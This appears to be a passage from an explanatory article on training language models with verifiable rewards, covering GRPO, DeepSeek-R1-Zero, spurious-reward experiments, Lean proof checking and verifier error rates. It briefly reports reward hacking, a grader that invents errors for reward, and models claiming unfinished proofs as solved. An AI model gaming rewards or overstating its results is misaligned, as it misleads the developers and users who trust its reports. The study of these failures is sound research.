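4. It raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative one. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

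The advantage is

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
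|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to penalise |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation also creates a bias, giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, because their rewards vary little.

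Two restraints keep each update small. One is the penalty for drifting from a reference model, as in RLHF. The other is clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion since the model wrote the answers.

Developers therefore need questions of suitable difficulty. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, had each model try every problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times. Their smaller models never solved any of one set of graph puzzles, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reinforce.

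### Running a program, matching a stored answer, and consulting a source

A verifier can run a program, compare an answer with a stored one, or look for a statement in a source text. All three checks are automatic, but each gives a signal about the truth of a different claim.

As with the Fibonacci function, running a program gives a truth signal only about how it behaves on the inputs tested.

A program can compare a model's answer with a stored reference answer in a millisecond, so the question is machine-checkable. But the reference answer can still be wrong, because its accuracy depends on whoever wrote it. The trivia key, for example, still lists Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa.

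The same is true of much RLVR in mathematics, although papers often call the stored answers "ground truth". The reward is a truth signal about the mathematics only if the program works out the answer itself or tests the proposed answer directly, for example by substituting it into an equation. Mathematical answer keys are still better evidence than most trivia keys, because anyone can redo the calculation and the answer doesn't change over time.

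Suppose a model says that a company's annual report gives its revenue as €5 million, and a program checks this against the text of the report. If the report gave €4 million, the reward would change even if everyone still believed it said €5 million, so the reward is a truth signal about what the report contains. But if the accountants had made an error, the same check would reward the model for repeating it, so the reward carries no truth signal about the company's actual revenue.

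### Why checking can be easier than solving

RLVR is practical because, for some problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Someone who tries the primes in order has to reach the twenty-fourth, 89, before finding one that divides 8,633 evenly. Checking the answer "89 and 97" takes one multiplication. Similarly, a sorting function can be hard to write, but it is easy to check whether the list it returns is in order.

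Other mathematical claims are harder to check. One of DeepSeek's example problems is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. If a is 3, substitution shows that x = 1 is a solution, because √(3 − √4) = 1. But the sum is 1 only if there are no other solutions, and substitution can't show that. It follows instead from the fact that as x increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they can be equal only once.

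A stored answer avoids this difficulty, because comparing two numbers is easy however hard the problem was. But it limits training to problems that somebody has already solved, whereas a program that tests answers directly can also be used on unsolved ones. For many facts, checking an answer is no easier than finding it. To check whether the poet was born on 3 May, a historian needs the same evidence she would need to discover the date.

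### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is a well-known demonstration of how much a model can improve with checked answers. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part compared a final mathematical answer with a stored one, or compiled a program and ran it on prepared test cases. The format part rewarded the model for writing its reasoning between designated markers. DeepSeek didn't reward any particular way of reasoning.

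DeepSeek also decided against learned reward models for these tasks, because it had found that in large-scale training they were vulnerable to reward hacking, where a model gains reward without accomplishing the task. A later stage of training for the finished R1 model did use preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could also lead to reward hacking.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the trained model's accuracy to 86.7%. Both scores after training are above the human competitors' average. The model also did well in programming competitions and on graduate-level science questions.

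R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training and included more checks of earlier steps and more alternative approaches, although no one had shown the model examples of these. However, the answers were hard to read and mixed languages, often Chinese and English. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added example answers and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the answers more readable but slightly less accurate.

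By late 2026, newer models had far surpassed R1-Zero in mathematics and programming. It is still a useful case because developers usually combine many kinds of feedback, while R1-Zero was trained after pretraining using only checked answers and a format reward. But DeepSeek's report doesn't compare R1-Zero with the same model trained on incorrect rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on rewarding correct answers.

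### Training with random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with smaller models in *Spurious Rewards*. They used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. They then tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500, of which it had solved 49.4% before this training.

| An answer earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
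|---|---|
| It matched the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It matched the most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| It matched an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards did, even though a coin toss is unrelated to the mathematics and so can't be a truth signal.

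The advantages of randomly rewarded answers average out to zero, so random rewards should have no consistent effect. In the 2026 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the observed effect to clipping. Suppose clipping begins when a token's probability has changed by 20%, and a token had a probability of 0.9 when the model wrote its answers. If earlier updates in the same round have pushed it below 0.72, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. Clipping never blocks increases for this token, because the upper limit would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.1 can reach both limits, 0.08 and 0.12, so clipping can block changes in either direction. Clipping therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

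In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code as part of its reasoning. No computer ran the code, so the model also had to predict the output. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

Shao and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. When they removed clipping, in three different ways, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, and the results depended on the random seed. To test the role of code, they made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which alone raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. A format reward stopped helping when it counted only answers without Python, but correct rewards still improved the model under the same restriction. So the code habit accounts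 for part of the gain from random rewards, but correct rewards also improved the model in some other way.

Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good. Random and incorrect rewards usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the Python sentence lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

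It is also unclear how far the bias that Shao and colleagues describe applies to R1. It probably mattered much less in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek set the clipping limit at 10, and a token's probability would have to rise elevenfold to reach it.

Critics have offered other explanations for the Qwen results, including a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that meaningless placeholder text sometimes improved its accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including this one, with those from other evaluations. They argue that an improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what a better prompt achieves without further training. Some of the 29.1-point and 21.4-point gains may therefore come from recovering abilities that a poor prompt had hidden.

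Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the pretraining text included test problems and their answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes such results unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random or incorrect rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. But Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, think such rewards can also help without contamination. They also found that making a model more confident in its usual outputs isn't enough to improve it.

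The best evidence in *Spurious Rewards* on this question comes from AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. Whether the reward is correct therefore seems to matter more on new problems. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include random rewards as a control.

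### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

Real answer keys contain some errors but are rarely random. Rahman and colleagues therefore replaced a chosen share of the stored answers, or labels, in their training data with each model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models improved almost as much as with clean labels. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% were wrong. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama models got worse results in both subjects, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

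One possible reason Qwen learned something useful despite so many false labels is that correct answers to different problems often share a method, while wrong answers come from many different mistakes. A method that works is then rewarded across many problems, even if most individual labels are wrong. Krestnikov's small pretrained models likewise favoured correct solutions when the errors were random. The random-reward results suggest that part of the gain may not depend on the labels.

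Llama learned the false labels nearly as fast as the true ones. In another experiment, with only eight correctly labelled problems, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct neared its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps but gained 29.7 points. Rahman and colleagues concluded that Llama was memorising answers while Qwen was learning methods that transferred to other problems. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when the answer was correct, according to assessments by a model judge.

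To test whether this came from earlier training, the researchers trained the base version of Llama3.2-3B further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with worked-out reasoning. The model then improved through reinforcement learning even when 70% of the labels were wrong. It did much worse when the example answers contained only final solutions. Whether a model can learn from a poor answer key therefore depends heavily on what it learned beforehand. A developer who tests an answer key on Qwen alone could easily overestimate its quality.

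### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. They study this with a measure called pass@k, in which a problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is correct.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 on average and the base model 2. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model about 99, because the base model's chance of failing any one problem 256 times in a row is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%.

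Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of the team's training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

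Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR finds good solutions more efficiently but doesn't create new ones. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. It also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though this comparison used only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

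Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. (This is a different team from the one that studied models misleading human raters.) They argue that a base model given hundreds of attempts at a hard problem can reach a simple numerical answer by luck. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

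One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, and used another model to judge the reasoning. When only the final answer had to be correct, the base model caught up on AIME 2024 and 2025 as the number of attempts grew. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The models differed little on easier tests and not at all on Minerva, which includes physics problems and free-form answers unlike the whole-number answers in the training data.

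Yue and colleagues had already checked for luck by reading some of the solutions themselves. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved each of these on less than 5% of attempts. They also found valid solutions to five of six similarly hard problems from AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes aren't all luck. Wen and colleagues covered far more answers, but they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge them and checked only selected cases by hand.

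Lucky guesses can't easily explain the disagreement about programming, because a program has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up in programming too, but Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had lasting gains over its starting model on most versions of a programming benchmark. The two teams tested different models with different training recipes, and AceReason's starting model had already learned from R1's solutions. RLVR may therefore extend what some models can do but not others.

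The disagreement also depends on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before training and nine times in ten afterwards. A user who asks once will notice a large change, but Yue and colleagues would still say that the model already had the ability. They acknowledge that the number of attempts must be limited, because even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Their limits, such as 128 or 1,024 attempts, are practical to test but somewhat arbitrary.

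Their conclusion is plausible for short training runs, because GRPO can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. Practice on easier problems might enable the model to solve a harder one, and GRPO could then learn from that one too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

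The outcome of this dispute matters less for truthfulness than for discovery. If a model gives the right answer once in twenty attempts and training raises that to nineteen in twenty, it has become much more accurate without solving any new problems. A correct check can do this by selecting true answers from those the model already produces.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards this as highly as a valid solution. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3, so a model that uses it while training on many fractions will miss some rewards.

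Wen and colleagues state this more generally. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that incorrect reasoning does, and p the share of answers with correct reasoning. The average reward is

pα + (1 − p)β

On average, answers with correct reasoning earn (1 − p)(α − β) more than this, and those with incorrect reasoning earn p(α − β) less. If α is greater than β, answers with correct reasoning therefore have a positive average advantage and the others have a negative one, so training will make correct reasoning more common even though no one checks it. For example, if p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average advantages in a large group are about +1.46 and −0.36.

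The assumption that α is greater than β can fail. If a model has learned a false rule that gives the right answer to a question, training can strengthen the rule. Even if the assumption holds on average, a flawed solution that always reaches the right answer still gets the full reward. The theorem also covers only the training questions, so it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. Yet for the median question of this kind, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. Some of the rejected solutions may have been valid, since the judge makes mistakes. But where the flaws were real, training on those questions could no longer remove them, because when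 all the answers in a group are correct, they all have an advantage of zero, including those with invalid reasoning.

Users who read the reasoning may therefore find false statements above a correct answer. To reward valid steps too, developers could use a model judge, which can be fooled, or have the model write its solution in a formal language and check it with a proof checker.

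## What a formal proof checker guarantees

A proof checker would reject the pupil's trick of crossing out the sixes in 16/64, because no rule of arithmetic allows it. Someone must first write the claim and its proof in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact definition. The checker needs no stored answer or rater, but it can't check whether the formal claim means what its author intended.

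### How Lean checks a proof

Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. Suppose somebody wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In words, the Lean statement would be

for all natural numbers a, b, k and m, if a = 2k and b = 2m, then there is an n with a + b = 2n

The proof supplies k + m as the value of n. It then shows that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), using the distributive law from the library.

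Lean's kernel checks that k + m is a natural number, that the distributive law applies and that the result matches the statement. If the proof used k × m instead of k + m, it would have to show that 2k + 2m = 2km. That equation is false when k is 1 and m is 2, so the kernel would reject any attempted proof of it.

People rarely write out every step of a formal proof. They use short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an expression, and programs expand these into a complete proof. Those programs are large and may contain bugs, but the kernel still checks the proof they produce, and it is small enough for experts to inspect. Programmers have also written independent kernels that can recheck the same proof.

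When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel accepts only what the rules allow and the proof adds no assumptions of its own. An author can add an assumption by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will process the file with only a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, or let a compiled program settle a calculation, which means trusting the compiler too. These additions are easy to find because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Ordinary proofs in Mathlib need at most three standard axioms beyond Lean's built-in rules.

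Being provable is different from being true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers. A false axiom would also let people prove false statements. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust the standard axioms, but those reasons don't come from the checker. An accepted proof is therefore very strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but a rejected proof shows only that this attempt failed.

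Proof checking still provides a signal for truth in mathematics, because the checker rejects any attempted proof of a false formal claim, no matter how many textbooks contain the claim.

### When the formal statement means something else

In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because −1 isn't a natural number and a Lean function has to return a value for every input. Mathlib's division by zero returns 0 for a similar reason. These conventions don't create contradictions, because they only fill in cases that ordinary arithmetic leaves undefined. But they can change what a statement means. The claim "there is a number x with 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean you can prove it by choosing x = 0.

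*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. A textbook states that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, taking for granted that the matrices have inverses. An AI system left that condition out of its Lean version, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix without one as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, which suggests that even a careful reader can easily miss such a mistake.

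### Translating mathematics automatically

Formalising mathematics by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models do it, a process called autoformalisation. The model may translate a statement alone or together with its proof. Lean can check that the translation compiles, meaning it is well-formed code, but not that it is faithful to the original.

*SHADOWBENCH* (2026) reviews the usual ways to check whether a formal translation is faithful to the original statement. One is to count the translations that compile, but a translation can compile and still differ from the original. A program can also try to prove the translation equivalent to a trusted one, but it may reject a correct translation that is formulated differently. Mathematicians who know Lean judge more reliably, but there aren't enough of them to check large collections.

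Zhang and colleagues measured the errors on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An expert agreed with 67 of a random sample of 70 accepted translations. The judges' rejections were less reliable, so the researchers checked how many of the rejected translations were wrong.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected and really wrong |
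|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 with drafting, search and Lean feedback | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

A majority of human reviewers confirmed that more than a quarter of the compiling translations in the second row were wrong. Feedback from Lean produced many of these errors, although it also helped GPT-5.2. Adding only that tool raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127 and the number that compiled but failed the judges from 9 to 76. If a model keeps repairing its code until it compiles, the result may state a different theorem from the original.

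The two newest models made far fewer detected errors, but the results in the last two rows are less certain. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for those rows, and two other models, including Opus 5.5, which was itself being evaluated, classified its rejections as justified or not. In a test against human labels, this procedure missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have been trained on them.

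These rows also show why a judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so about 92% of its rejections are mistakes.

### Training with a proof checker: AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning with Lean as the source of reward.

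1. A version of Google's Gemini model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produces several versions of each problem, about 80 million statements in all.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove a statement. A neural network suggests tactics, Lean applies them and reports what remains to be proved, and a search program explores the most promising continuations.
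3. If Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the steps that led to it.
4. The improved network tries again, and can now prove some statements that were too hard before.

Nobody has to supply solutions or know which statements are true. Translation errors do little harm at this stage, because proving or disproving a mistranslated problem is still good practice. The reward is a truth signal about the formal statement, even if that statement doesn't match the original problem.

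For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is being tested. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it generates variants of the target problem and runs the same reinforcement learning on only those variants. For example, if the target problem is about all whole numbers, a variant might be about only primes.

In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a score high enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest. The translation into Lean mattered here, and people wrote the formal statements by hand. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

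Other Lean systems have since gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) presents AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, which works on open research problems. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* states that Nexus resolved long-standing problems on its own and that a computer verified every proof.

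According to The Decoder, even an unfinished formal proof shows experts exactly which parts remain unsolved, so they don't have to recheck the rest. Nexus also found flawed formalisations in the literature. A surprisingly short proof of a famous open problem often means that somebody mistranslated the problem into formal language.

A proof checker doesn't show whether a result is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another system formalised the proofs in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of the problems had already appeared in a Chinese selection test in 2012.

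### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, and so do most chatbots. In competitions, graders read the whole argument and usually award up to seven points per problem, with partial credit for real progress. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov and colleagues, 2025) graded leading models of early 2025 this way on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. In the first round, every model averaged below 5% of the available points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added later, got about 25%.

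These models did well in competitions that asked only for a number. When they had to write proofs, they skipped essential steps, treating them as obvious, or generalised from a few small cases, and they usually claimed to have solved the problem. Some put a final answer in a box although the problem didn't ask for one, probably because they had been trained on final answers. Models used as judges gave the proofs far more points than the human graders did.

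The models improved quickly. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs for five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had former Olympiad medallists grade the proofs. A Google DeepMind model got the same score from the official graders.

To train a model on written proofs, developers need a grader that can read millions of them. DeepSeek trained its own for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Experts first scored proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. A model then learned to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. But it could still earn its reward by giving a bad proof a low score for an error it had made up. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed errors were real, and made the grader's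 reward depend on that as well.

DeepSeek then used the grader's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and it got a higher reward if its assessment agreed with the grader's, so admitting a mistake was rewarded more than denying it. As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each one and used the results as new training data, without asking experts again. The final system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

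A reward from a grader trained on experts' judgements carries more information about a proof than a reward based only on the final answer, and it doesn't require the proof to be formalised. But the grader can miss the same errors the experts miss. If it repeatedly misses a certain kind of gap, training will reward proofs with that gap. A proof checker's kernel would reject those proofs if somebody translated them faithfully into its formal language.

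Answers to research problems are harder to grade because few people may be able to judge them. OpenAI gave an internal model ten research-level problems, and the company's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open and experts evaluated the output. It counted 13 successes, but the system had found some of these answers in existing literature.

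### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, selected from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and include claims about several famous open questions. OpenAI says in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it has published Lean proofs for many of the results and will add more.

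About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's repository have a Lean proof, according to repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math*, 2026). A company representative said about half were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

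The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct statements. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the sign error. Infobae also reports that later corrections addressed faults that had invalidated a manuscript's conclusions.

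Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Confirming a proof takes longer than finding a sign error in it. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings when they came out, and press reports up to late November don't include a count of the results that outside mathematicians have confirmed. Some manuscripts are hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

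A manuscript may contain mistakes even when its result has a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted, even though the written argument was wrong.

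They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most prominent result. In September 2026, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the starting conditions are smooth. OpenAI published a written proof that this can happen, along with a Lean version. One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs between the two versions in both content and proof.

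Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, after checking that its final statement and definitions are right, but a mathematician who wants to use the written lemma still has to check it.

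Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. A particular paper may still be easy to translate and check.

In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI had a Lean version one day after the proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, will lead the review with Ryan Williams of MIT. When a claim has a formal proof, reviewers can start with a short list of definitions and the final statement, which is much less work than following the whole argument. By contrast, OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page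 proof about Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct.

### Formally verified software

Programmers can use proof checkers too. They write a specification, a formal description of what a program should do, and then prove that the program meets it. Such a proof can cover every possible input, while a unit test covers only the inputs somebody chose. CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, comes with a proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program requires. The proof relies on formal descriptions of C and the processor, so it doesn't rule out a fault in the chip.

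People still have to choose the specification. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting function must return a list in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Finding other mistakes requires facts from outside the code. A payroll program may provably deduct 20% tax from every salary, but somebody has to look up whether the legal rate is 20%.

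## When an answer passes the check and is still wrong

A payroll program can pass every test its programmers wrote and still deduct the wrong tax. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer like this, the mistake is called a false positive. When it rejects a right answer, the mistake is called a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

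The share of rewarded answers that are wrong depends on these rates and on how often the model is right. Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, and a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them right. The verifier accepts 90 of the right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so a third of the rewarded answers are wrong.

| Tasks the model solves | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
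|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 90% | 810 | 5 | 0.6% |

The reward is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where the model has the most to learn. GRPO makes this worse. If every answer in a group is wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as it would a lone correct one.

### How often verifiers are wrong

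*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, for example when a model writes 0.5 and the stored answer is 1/2. One audit tested four configurations of common mathematics verifiers on stored answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found that one checker always accepted answers that were off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

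Unit tests tend to accept some wrong programs, because they cover only some inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success fell by up to 28.9%. Language models used as judges also tend to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

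An error rate measured before training can also go out of date. One verifier that worked without a reference answer caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Nearly all the rates in the review come from fixed sets of answers, so they may not reflect such changes.

### Errors that occur at random

Suppose the verifier with the 5% and 10% error rates makes its mistakes at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.05. The difference is

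1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 0.85

With a perfect verifier it would be 1, so training still favours right answers, but less strongly. At zero the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero training favours wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error a model can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers, choosing the groups at random each time. This turns each advantage in the group into its negative. If it happens to 30% of groups, the average push on the model is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its normal size, but still in the right direction.

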